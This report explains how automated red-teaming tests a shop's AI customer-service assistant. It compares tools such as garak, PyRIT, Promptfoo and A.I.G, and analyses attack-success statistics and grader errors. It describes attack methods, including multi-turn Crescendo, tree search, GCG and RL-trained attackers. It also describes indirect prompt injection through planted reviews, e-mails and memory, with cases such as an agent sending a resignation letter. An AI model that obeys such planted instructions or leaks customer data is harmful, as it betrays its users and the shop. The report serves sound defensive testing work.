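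However, a library's prompts are not written for the kitchenware shop. Many are requests for things like malware or weapons instructions, so they test the provider's safety rules more than the shop's refund policy. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a test with a set plan is brittle and covers only a limited part of what a model might receive, and that well-protected models may recognise some or all of garak's ready-made prompts. Srivastava and colleagues cite a tool called ASTRAL, whose automatically generated tests exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections.

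A platform can get more tests from a library by rewriting its prompts. Garak can paraphrase them, translate them into another language and back, or encode them. A.I.G has about 70 encodings and similar disguises. The idea is that safety training uses mostly ordinary text, so a capable model may interpret a disguised request correctly but fail to refuse it. Ordinary code can apply most of these disguises for free, but the shop still pays for the assistant's reply and the grader's verdict on each message, and applying 70 disguises to 60 goals would produce 4,200 messages.

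Rewriting a request changes how it looks, but not what it asks for or the order in which the attacker asks. A disguised one-line request may therefore never reveal that the assistant would approve a refund for a customer who first spends five messages building up a false story. An attempt can also fail because the model didn't understand the disguise, in which case switching to a more capable model could make the shop less safe.

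Multi-turn attacker models can build up a false story over several messages, generating each one in response to the target's last reply. One well-known method, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards the goal. When the target refuses, A.I.G's version returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries another direction. Promptfoo's Hydra also uses information from other conversations in the same scan, according to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*.

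Every turn requires an extra call to the attacker model, and two runs may go differently. Promptfoo recommends using these methods on fewer tests and with a cheaper model. Its *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* claims that multi-turn attacks "routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks". That is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the increase for the shop's assistant could be quite different.

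Some multi-turn attacks work without an attacker model. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* includes methods that send a fixed sequence of messages. These are typically the cheapest option and send the same messages each time, but they can't adapt to the assistant's replies. Strands' developers recommend running a mix of methods and seeing which attacks succeed. Promptfoo tells most users that two adaptive methods are enough for "comprehensive coverage". That claim is too strong, because those methods determine how an attack reaches the assistant, and a tester who left out the poisoned-document category would still miss the kettle review.

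In a score-guided search, the platform tries several versions of a prompt, has a grader score the responses, and develops the versions with the best scores. Tree-of-attacks search, which PyRIT and A.I.G both offer, works this way. A search that keeps the four best prompts and writes three variations of each for five rounds would send 60 attempts per goal, or 3,600 for the shop's 60 goals.

An automated search can find wordings that a person wouldn't think of, but it depends heavily on its scores. When all the responses are flat refusals, the scores may be too similar to guide the search. When the grader wrongly rewards a certain style of answer, the search will produce more answers in that style.

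Some searches use the model's weights instead of its replies. Garak includes one called GCG, which calculates which tokens to change to make a forbidden answer more likely. The shop has no access to a rented model's weights, so it would have to develop the attack on an open model and then try it on the rented one. Derczynski and colleagues describe such attacks as highly transferable between models, though an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

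Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself. The attacker makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attacks more likely. Once trained, the attacker can write new attacks without a long search for each goal. Training requires specialist staff and many attempts on the target or a substitute, so a small business is more likely to buy such an attacker than to build one. These attackers tend to repeat the few tricks that earn the highest reward unless the developers also reward variety.

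Garak includes an attacker model that its developers fine-tuned on conversations that had led other models to fail, such as by producing abusive text. This method is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it teaches the attacker to imitate attacks that have already worked, while reinforcement learning can also reward new ones.

### What testing an agent adds

A platform that only sends chat messages tests just one of the assistant's four sources of input. To test the other three, it has to put text into reviews, order notes and stored memory, then have an innocent customer ask a question that brings that text into the assistant's context.

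Some tools use a simplified test for indirect injection. A.I.G, for example, puts a pretend document in a chat message and asks the agent to summarise it. A hidden instruction in the document tells the agent to add a marker word to its answer, so the platform can check whether the injection worked by looking for that word.

The marker is a good idea, but the shortcut puts the hostile text under the user label, which a real review wouldn't have. The plugin experiments showed that the label can determine whether a planted comment works. The shortcut also skips the search that determines whether the assistant retrieves the review. The shop's tester should therefore post the review in the private copy and let the normal software fetch it.

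Testing an agent's memory takes at least two steps. In Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents*, the test first gives the agent something to remember, then sends a message meant to corrupt that memory. A later question shows which version the agent uses. For the shop, that question should come in a new visit.

Tool calls matter as much as the text of the reply. The assistant might write "I can't share that information" after e-mailing it to a stranger. Or it might write "I've refunded your order" without calling the refund tool, which is a false promise, though the shop has lost no money yet. A grader that sees only the reply would misjudge both cases. Strands Agents grades the full record of what the agent did, including tool calls, and Promptfoo can collect a similar record while the agent runs.

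With that record, ordinary code can replace some of the grader's judgement. The tester can write a rule that counts any call to the e-mail tool with an outside address as a failure, whatever the reply says. A.I.G uses a related check for server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a company's server fetch an address chosen by the attacker. It puts a unique string, called a canary token, on a web page it controls and reports the flaw only if the string appears in the agent's reply.

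Other failures, such as authorisation flaws, are harder to check because the grader needs to know what the user is allowed to see. An order with a name and address looks the same whether it belongs to the person asking or to someone else. Yang and colleagues therefore rate their evidence for these flaws as subjective.

The shop can solve this by having the tester create two fake customer accounts in the private copy and put a different made-up phrase in each one's order. If the second customer's phrase appears in the first customer's conversation, the assistant has leaked data, and a simple text search will prove it. The private copy also needs a dummy payment service and a mail server that stores messages without sending them, because an automated run may trigger hundreds of refunds in an evening.

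The platform should reset everything between attacks. Otherwise, a note that one attack saves in the assistant's memory could make the next one succeed, and the report would list the wrong attack as the cause. Strands Agents saves the state of each agent and restores it before the next case. The shop still has to restore its own order database and remove planted reviews.

When an attack succeeds, the tester may want to know which part of the system failed. Promptfoo can test a single component, such as the code that selects a tool. This helps developers find the fault quickly, but it doesn't replace testing the tools together.

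### Four open-source tools

Garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and A.I.G are all free to download, so a company pays mainly for model calls and the tester's time. The tools were originally built to solve different problems.

| Tool | Developed by | Best suited to | Sources of attacks | How it decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere | Scanning a model or chatbot for known weaknesses | Fixed prompts, rewriting, search, a fine-tuned attacker | Keywords and trained classifiers |
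| PyRIT | Microsoft | Building custom tests, or running ready-made ones | Datasets, rewriting, multi-turn attackers, tree search | Several kinds of scorer, including custom ones |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | Testing a particular application against its own rules | Attacks written from the description, rewriting, adaptive attackers | Detectors and a grader that the tester can instruct |
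| A.I.G | Tencent | Checking an agent together with its servers and tool code | Fixed prompts, rewriting, multi-turn attackers, tree search | Markers and canary tokens where possible, otherwise a model |

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds computers on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies. Their 2024 paper describes two kinds of detector. Keyword detectors look for phrases that suggest a particular attack worked, so they miss anything phrased differently. Trained classifiers handle new wording better, but each detects only one type of output, such as abusive language. Neither would catch a wrong answer about a shop's 30-day refund limit, although a programmer could add a detector that does.

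PyRIT began as a library for professional red teamers who write their own code. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* now also offers a single command that runs a ready-made "scenario" of attacks, data and scoring. One family of scenarios is named after garak and covers encoding attacks, so the tools overlap. According to Microsoft's *User guide*, PyRIT can also transform images, sound and video, which would matter if the shop let customers send photos of broken kettles.

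PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. The review warns that PyRIT's database stores harmful prompts and any data the target leaks. The shop should restrict access to those records and delete them when it no longer needs them.

Promptfoo fits the shop's problem most closely, because the tester can describe the assistant and add her own rules without writing a program. The scanner runs on her computer, but by default Promptfoo's cloud service generates the attacks. She should find out what the service receives before she describes unreleased features or tests with real customer data.

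A.I.G covers parts of the system that the other three don't. It checks more than 75 kinds of AI software for known flaws, using over 1,400 rules, and uses a language model to review the code of MCP tool servers. The shop would benefit from these checks if it ran its own AI servers, but if it rents everything from a platform, most of that work is the platform's responsibility.

Yang and colleagues at Tencent compare A.I.G with other open-source tools in a table whose columns they chose, and only A.I.G gets full marks in every column. They give Promptfoo no credit for testing tools and protocols, although Promptfoo lists tests for MCP attacks. The two products do this differently, since A.I.G reads a tool server's code and Promptfoo attacks through the agent, but the table's symbol for partial support would have been fairer.

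A list of features also can't show which tool finds the most flaws. The chapter on A.I.G's agent tests explains the method but doesn't measure how many real flaws it detects. The shop could run a small trial by putting known faults, such as an e-mail tool that accepts any address, back into the private copy and seeing which red-teaming tools report them.

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues criticised AI red-teaming tools as mostly research code, rarely maintained or designed for large-scale use, in contrast to the mature tools of conventional penetration testers. PyRIT's scanner and Promptfoo's range of targets suggest that this criticism is now too broad, at least for tools with a large company behind them.

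### ASAPP's customer-service agents

ASAPP sells AI agents that handle customer service for other companies. It has built Promptfoo into its testing, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, which relays ASAPP's account. ASAPP calls the result Continuous Red Teaming and says it screens for more than 50 types of vulnerability.

ASAPP's tests cover three areas, all of which would be relevant to the kitchenware shop. ASAPP tries to jailbreak the model or get it to make unauthorised legal and business commitments. It plants hostile documents in the knowledge base and checks whether personal details leak from one conversation to another. It also checks whether attackers can use an agent's tools to reach data without permission or explore a company's internal network. ASAPP records an attack success rate for each model update, so it can in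 principle notice when an update makes its agents easier to attack.

The account gives no results, such as a success rate or the flaws the tests have found, and omits how many attempts ASAPP makes for each goal. ASAPP's security chief claims that the system "automatically identifies and fixes weaknesses in real time", but the account doesn't explain how it fixes them. Finding an attack that works is much easier to automate than deciding whether to remove a tool, restrict a credential or rewrite a policy.

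The case shows that a customer-service vendor considers repeated automated tests worth selling to its clients. If the kitchenware shop bought ASAPP's product, it should ask whether the tests include its own system prompt, help pages and refund tool. A good result for the vendor's standard agent would be weak evidence that a tool the shop added afterwards is secure.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

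OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents, and to continue developing the open-source version. According to OpenAI, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions in March, but by April Promptfoo's developers had written on its GitHub page that it was part of OpenAI and would keep its open-source licence.

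OpenAI's *Red teaming* now offers large companies a managed service and directs everyone else to the open-source version. OpenAI allows customers to test only systems they own or have express permission to test.

The purchase changes little about how the kitchenware shop's tests run, but OpenAI now owns the tool. Promptfoo's documentation also lists an OpenAI model as the default for generating attacks, so if the shop rents its assistant's model from OpenAI, the attacker, the target and the tool could all come from the same company. The shop can choose a different attacker model in the settings, and a second tool from another developer would give it a more independent check.

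## How far can an automated test result be trusted?

Suppose the kitchenware shop's platform reports an attack success rate of 10%. The owner can't tell whether that is good until she knows what the platform counted, how many attempts it made, which goals the attacks had and how it graded the replies. Changing any of these can double or halve the figure even if the assistant stays the same.

### Attempts and goals

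A vendor could truthfully report an attack success rate per attempt or per goal, and the two can be very far apart. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems by solving puzzles. Only 1.97% of the attempts worked, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the puzzles they tried.

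If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 18% (the planted kettle review) | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

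Published comparisons sometimes give one attack more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG, a search that uses the model's weights. That method left each harmful request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks tokens. It collected 392 replies per request and graded the most promising one, while GCG got only one reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

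They also reran part of the experiment with one reply per request. The success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, so most of the advantage came from trying repeatedly at settings that make replies more varied. In a second experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A large published comparison had reported 88% for the best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a platform that advertises a sophisticated attack should show that the attack succeeds more often than plain requests sent the same number of times.

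All the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes PyRIT, but their main objection is arithmetical, so readers can check it themselves.

### Which goals count

Suppose the shop's 10% means the platform reached 6 of its 60 goals. If the tester adds 60 requests for malware and the model refuses them all, the rate drops to 5%, even though customers can still get the same six improper results. Srivastava and colleagues propose scoring attacks that fit the product's business separately from those that don't, which would expose this padding.

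Badly chosen goals can also make a model look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" requests behind the large jailbreak comparison and found that one only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but they judged that only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The comparison had reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban.

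### Where the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than it predicts, but less often if the shop locks accounts after three suspicious tool calls. If the assistant gives almost the same reply every time, testers learn little more from 100 repetitions of one message than from the first.

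Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks on 6 of the shop's 60 goals work 10% of the time, and attacks on the other 54 never work. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula gives a prediction that the attacker will reach 63% of the goals after 100 attempts at each. The true figure is about 10%, because the attacker can reach only the six goals where attacks sometimes work.

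A tester can avoid this by estimating a separate rate for each goal, but she may then make the opposite mistake. An attack that works once in 500 tries on average has an 82% chance of failing every time in a test of 100 tries. She would record its rate as zero and predict that it will never work, yet an attacker who tries 1,000 times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, using 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. They applied the simple formula to each request's success rate over 100 attempts to predict the result for 1,000 attempts. The predictions missed the true result by 12 percentage points on average and were never too high.

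Their own method estimates how the success rates are spread across all the requests, including those that haven't succeeded yet. It predicts the share of goals reached after *N* attempts from the share reached after a smaller number, *n*:

Share after *N* = 1 − (1 − share after *n*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^*α*

The number *α* comes from the same test data and controls how fast the share grows. If the attacker reaches 40% of goals in 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. It assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

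More attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters was less successful than a specially trained attacker model on the first try, but more successful by the 15th. A company that ranks attacks by a single try may defend against the wrong one first.

### What a clean result rules out

If an attack never works in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 300 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

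The limit applies only to the attacks tried, in the proportions tried. If the 300 attempts were five at each of 60 goals, the 1% limit is for the average success rate across those goals. For any single goal, five failed attempts only bring the limit down to 45%. A real attacker will also concentrate on whatever works rather than pick at random from the platform's list.

Automated tests often try each attack only a few times. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak to test models with 35 kinds of attack, taking three replies for each. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, so a clean result for one attack on one model proves very little. Totals over many attacks are more reliable.

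A measured success rate is also uncertain. The planted review worked in 9 of 50 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%. Suppose a different attack works in 1 of 50 attempts before a model update and 6 of 50 afterwards. Even if the update had changed nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time. The tester should run more attempts on both versions before blaming the provider. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate from one session may not reproduce, and recommend using results from a series of runs as the benchmark.

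### When the grader is wrong

Suppose 2% of attack attempts really succeed. The grader catches 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures by mistake. In 1,000 attempts, there are 20 successes and 980 failures, so the grader flags 18 successes and 49 failures. The platform reports a success rate of 6.7%, but only about 27% of the flagged attempts really succeeded.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

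Reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the shop's developers fixed the flaw completely, this platform would still report 5%, and the owner might think the fix had hardly worked. False findings become more common when the platform tries each goal up to 10 times and stops at the first flag. If the grader's mistakes were independent, the platform would report a finding for about 40% of the goals, or 24 of the shop's 60, even if the assistant resisted every attack.

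A tester who knows the grader's error rates can calculate the true failure rate of 2% from the measured 6.7%. But she needs to know them precisely. If she assumed that the grader wrongly flags 6% of passing responses as failures when the real figure is 5%, she would calculate a true failure rate of 0.8%.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human judgements of 596 replies to harmful requests. One was a classifier trained for the job, and the other three were small general-purpose models given short grading instructions. In the table, precision is the share of a grader's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful replies it caught. The last column gives success rates inferred from Gao's figures.

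| Grader | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The graders scored identical replies, so the choice of grader alone moved the result from 3% to 53%. Larger models with better instructions might do much better, and Gao acknowledges that the untuned wording may explain some of the missed cases. He recommends multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, which removes the false flags but doesn't add back the successes that the grader missed.

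The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies, but it did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,642 human judgements of replies that five kinds of attack had drawn from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier's score on replies to plain requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the model. The four graders tested averaged only slightly better than chance.

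That result probably understates how accurate graders are over a whole run. People judged only replies that a fifth automated grader had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. But flagged replies are the ones that appear in a platform's report, so the shop can't dismiss the finding.

Using several graders doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that on some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong. In one comparison, sending many slightly altered copies of a request looked like the most successful attack because each copy gave the grader another chance to flag a reply by mistake. After a correction for these false flags, it was the least successful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting it as a success.

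A grader can also distort a comparison between two products even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They also cite a published case in which Claude Haiku appeared safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a simple rule, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT grader, with rates of 64% and 36%.

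These studies concern harmful text, which takes judgement to grade, but ordinary code can detect the shop's worst failures, such as an e-mail sent to an outside address. The tester should report those results separately from the grader's judgements about tone or policy.

For the rest, she has to read some replies herself. In the example above, she could read all 67 flagged replies and discard the 49 flagged by mistake. Finding the two missed successes among the 933 unflagged replies is harder, since reading 100 at random gives her only a 20% chance of seeing either. She would do better to start with the unflagged replies that came with a tool call.

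### The same models, four scanners

Researchers at Fujitsu ran four open-source scanners against the same four models in 2024. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, report these success rates for jailbreaks:

| Scanner | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
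| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Each scanner used its own attacks and grader, so the table can't show which scanner is better. It does show that choosing a model from a single scan is risky. Command R was the easiest model to jailbreak in three scanners' tests but the second safest in PyRIT's. Llama 3 came first or second in every row.

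The researchers also labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' graders. Garak's grader made the most errors, misjudging up to 37% of successful attacks. One scanner classed a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model was offering to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

These tools have changed a great deal since then. PyRIT, for example, has gone from version 0.2 to past 1.0, so the figures are now useful only as history. But Brokman and colleagues also recommended describing a scanner as covering a type of flaw only if its grader can recognise that flaw with a minimum level of accuracy, and that advice still applies.

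### People against programs

On Crucible, people who used automation for a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. Automation may not explain the whole gap, because users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack script may also be better at attacking language models by hand.

Part of the gap between automated and manual sessions may reflect persistence, because Mulla and colleagues classified sessions partly by length. They began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models for less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after three messages therefore counted as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues can't separate the effect of persistence from that of skill or automation. They also work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible.

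The more detailed results suggest both approaches are useful. Automation did best on puzzles that required a systematic search, while people who solved certain creative puzzles by hand often did so about five times faster. Fully automated efforts succeeded in 76.9% of cases and mixed ones in 63.1%. This gap doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because people may have turned to a mixed approach on puzzles they had already failed to solve.

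Even in a carefully designed contest, the organizers would have to decide what to count. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts. A program may therefore succeed less often per attempt but find more flaws in a day. For the shop, the most relevant comparison would be how many serious, confirmed flaws each finds for the same money.

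People and programs also tend to miss different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss effective but strange-looking inputs that automated searches can find when they have access to a model's weights. However, a person who has worked in a shop knows how customers try to get money they aren't owed. Microsoft's AI red team has kept its human testers, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes the team's move to red teaming "supported by automation".

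### The rule nobody wrote down

Suppose the kitchenware shop has an offer on pans: buy three and get the cheapest free. A customer chooses pans priced at $50, $40 and $30 and pays $90. A week later, she asks the assistant to refund the two expensive ones. It pays her $90, and she keeps the third pan for nothing.

Staff at the shop have always recalculated the offer in such cases. Without the two returned pans, the customer no longer qualifies for a free one, so staff would refund $60. But nobody put this practice in the system prompt, the returns policy or the platform's description of the assistant.

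The platform could simulate this conversation 10,000 times and never report a problem, because the order belongs to the customer, the return is within 30 days and each refund matches the listed price. Even a rule that total refunds must not exceed the amount paid would allow these refunds. No one has attacked the model, and an honest customer could get the free pan by accident. Running more simulations reduces the uncertainty about failures that the grader can detect, but the grader would still miss violations of a rule that only the staff know.

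To find such rules, the tester should talk to the employees who handled refunds before the assistant did. She can ask which requests they refused, look through old disputes, and write a test for each rule she finds. The refund program should also calculate the amount itself, using the shop's existing rules for offers, so that the assistant can't get it wrong.

The range of attacks tested also depends on the operator. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) observes that using PyRIT well requires knowing which attacks suit a target and how to configure and combine the tools that rewrite prompts. An inexperienced tester might, for example, run hundreds of encoded requests for malware but never plant a customer review containing malicious instructions.

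She can check this against the shop's list of 28 paths. If the platform only sends chat messages, it can test at most seven of them, one for each sink, and a 0% success rate doesn't cover the other 21. The report should list the untested paths next to the success rate, along with any path where the attack never reached the model. For example, if the search didn't retrieve the review containing an attack, the assistant's resistance to that attack wasn't tested.

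### When a model developer owns the tool

OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, whose tool customers use to test OpenAI's models. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to keep working on the open-source version and to give Frontier customers reports that help them document their tests and monitor changes. It made no commitment there about editorial independence for Promptfoo's team or equal treatment of competitors' models.

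Concern is reasonable because the default attacks, the grader's instructions and the severity scale all affect which model looks safest, and OpenAI profits if its own model does. The results could favor OpenAI's models without being falsified. For example, the tool's developers could be slow to add an attack that works especially well on those models, and few customers would notice that it was missing.

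In OpenAI's favour, outsiders can read the open-source code and compare its results with those of other tools. A model developer may also know about weaknesses that an outside company would take longer to find. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want honest tests, because a customer whose agent leaks data may blame the platform it runs on.

Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent have the same conflict as OpenAI, since they develop tools to test AI while having commercial interests in it. Security vendors that sell guardrails have the opposite incentive, because alarming results help their sales. Choosing a tool from a company without its own models would therefore replace one bias with another.

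Even if OpenAI had no commercial interest in the results, an attacker, assistant and grader that all use models from one developer might share blind spots. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that models used as graders can favour their own output.

The shop can check for both problems without knowing anyone's motives. The tester can save the attacks, add some from a second tool, also run them all on another provider's model, and grade both sets of replies with code or by hand. If the shop has to convince a business partner that its assistant is safe, the saved conversations and tool calls will be better evidence than a score from its model supplier's software.

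## Does testing make the product safer, or must the design change?

The planted kettle review worked in 18% of conversations. The shop can try to lower that figure by finding similar attacks and making the assistant resist them, or it can change the product so that a hijacked assistant does little harm. Model developers have spent far more on the first approach than any shop could, so their results are a fair guide to what it achieves.

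### Turning attacks into training data

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that clicks and types for the user, and any page or e-mail it reads may contain hostile instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack this agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator returns the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker can revise the injection several times before finalizing it.

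In one OpenAI demonstration, an attacker put a malicious e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI's post gives no success rates for attacks before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

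Google published figures for a similar programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether planted text could make Gemini leak private details, such as a passport number, through an e-mail or a calendar entry. In every setting, at least one of their three attack methods worked on more than 70% of test cases against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

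The researchers then generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses in which the model stuck to the user's request, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. In the two scenarios they report, the average attack success rate across the three methods fell from 89% to 42%.

Results varied widely around that average. Against the calendar tool, the success rate of a method that produces strings of random tokens fell from 98.6% to zero, but the rate for a tree-of-attacks search, which writes ordinary language, fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The researchers had left the calendar tool out of the training data to see whether the model's resistance would carry over to an unfamiliar tool. Against the e-mail tool, which the training did cover, the success rate of the same search fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. These figures are for the model alone, and Google's public product has further guardrails.

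A fixed set of attacks would have produced much better results. The researchers also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They acknowledge that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion if they had stopped there.

The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's usefulness. For example, the new model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, although that is a coarse measure.

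Shi and colleagues run their attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. They found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to hijack, which gives the kitchenware shop another reason to rerun its saved attacks before changing models.

The shop can't retrain a rented model, though. It benefits from the provider's training only when it adopts a new version, and that training won't cover the shop's refund policy. The shop's own test findings can help it choose a model, rewrite the system prompt or remove a permission.

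### What a recent system card shows

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports how the company tested the model, includes results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

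Anthropic also tested its models in a web browser, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. It compared the model alone with "auto mode", which adds two safeguards. One flags hostile text in tool results before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, auto mode |
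|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was hijacked almost as often as Opus 4.8, but no attack on it succeeded in auto mode. The safeguards nearly eliminated the differences between models. However, attacks tuned to those safeguards might have succeeded more often, and zero successes in 1,290 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%.

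Safeguards need testing as much as models do. In an earlier test of Anthropic's browser agent, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 7.6% with the original safeguards. Without the test, Anthropic might have kept relying on safeguards that barely reduced successful attacks. An improved set cut the rate to 1.4%.

Anthropic's coding tests used Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, only 0.56% of the attempts worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Shade had practised on the same scenarios, an advantage that real attackers rarely have, but it had practised against older models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

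The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures support both conclusions.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

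Two of the defences change only the prompt. One uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, much as the shop's developers did after the planted review, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against a model that Meta had trained to resist injection rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

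Filters did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four tested filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, because a successful injection can look like an ordinary business note. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate notes.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who, in the filter tests, could also see the filter's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Someone trying to get a free kettle from one shop would be unlikely to go to such trouble. An attack on a popular chatbot plugin would be worth more effort, because the same text might work on thousands of sites.

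More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd's combined efforts with a single program, but it shows that people can find attacks even when an automated scan finds none.

### Two public competitions

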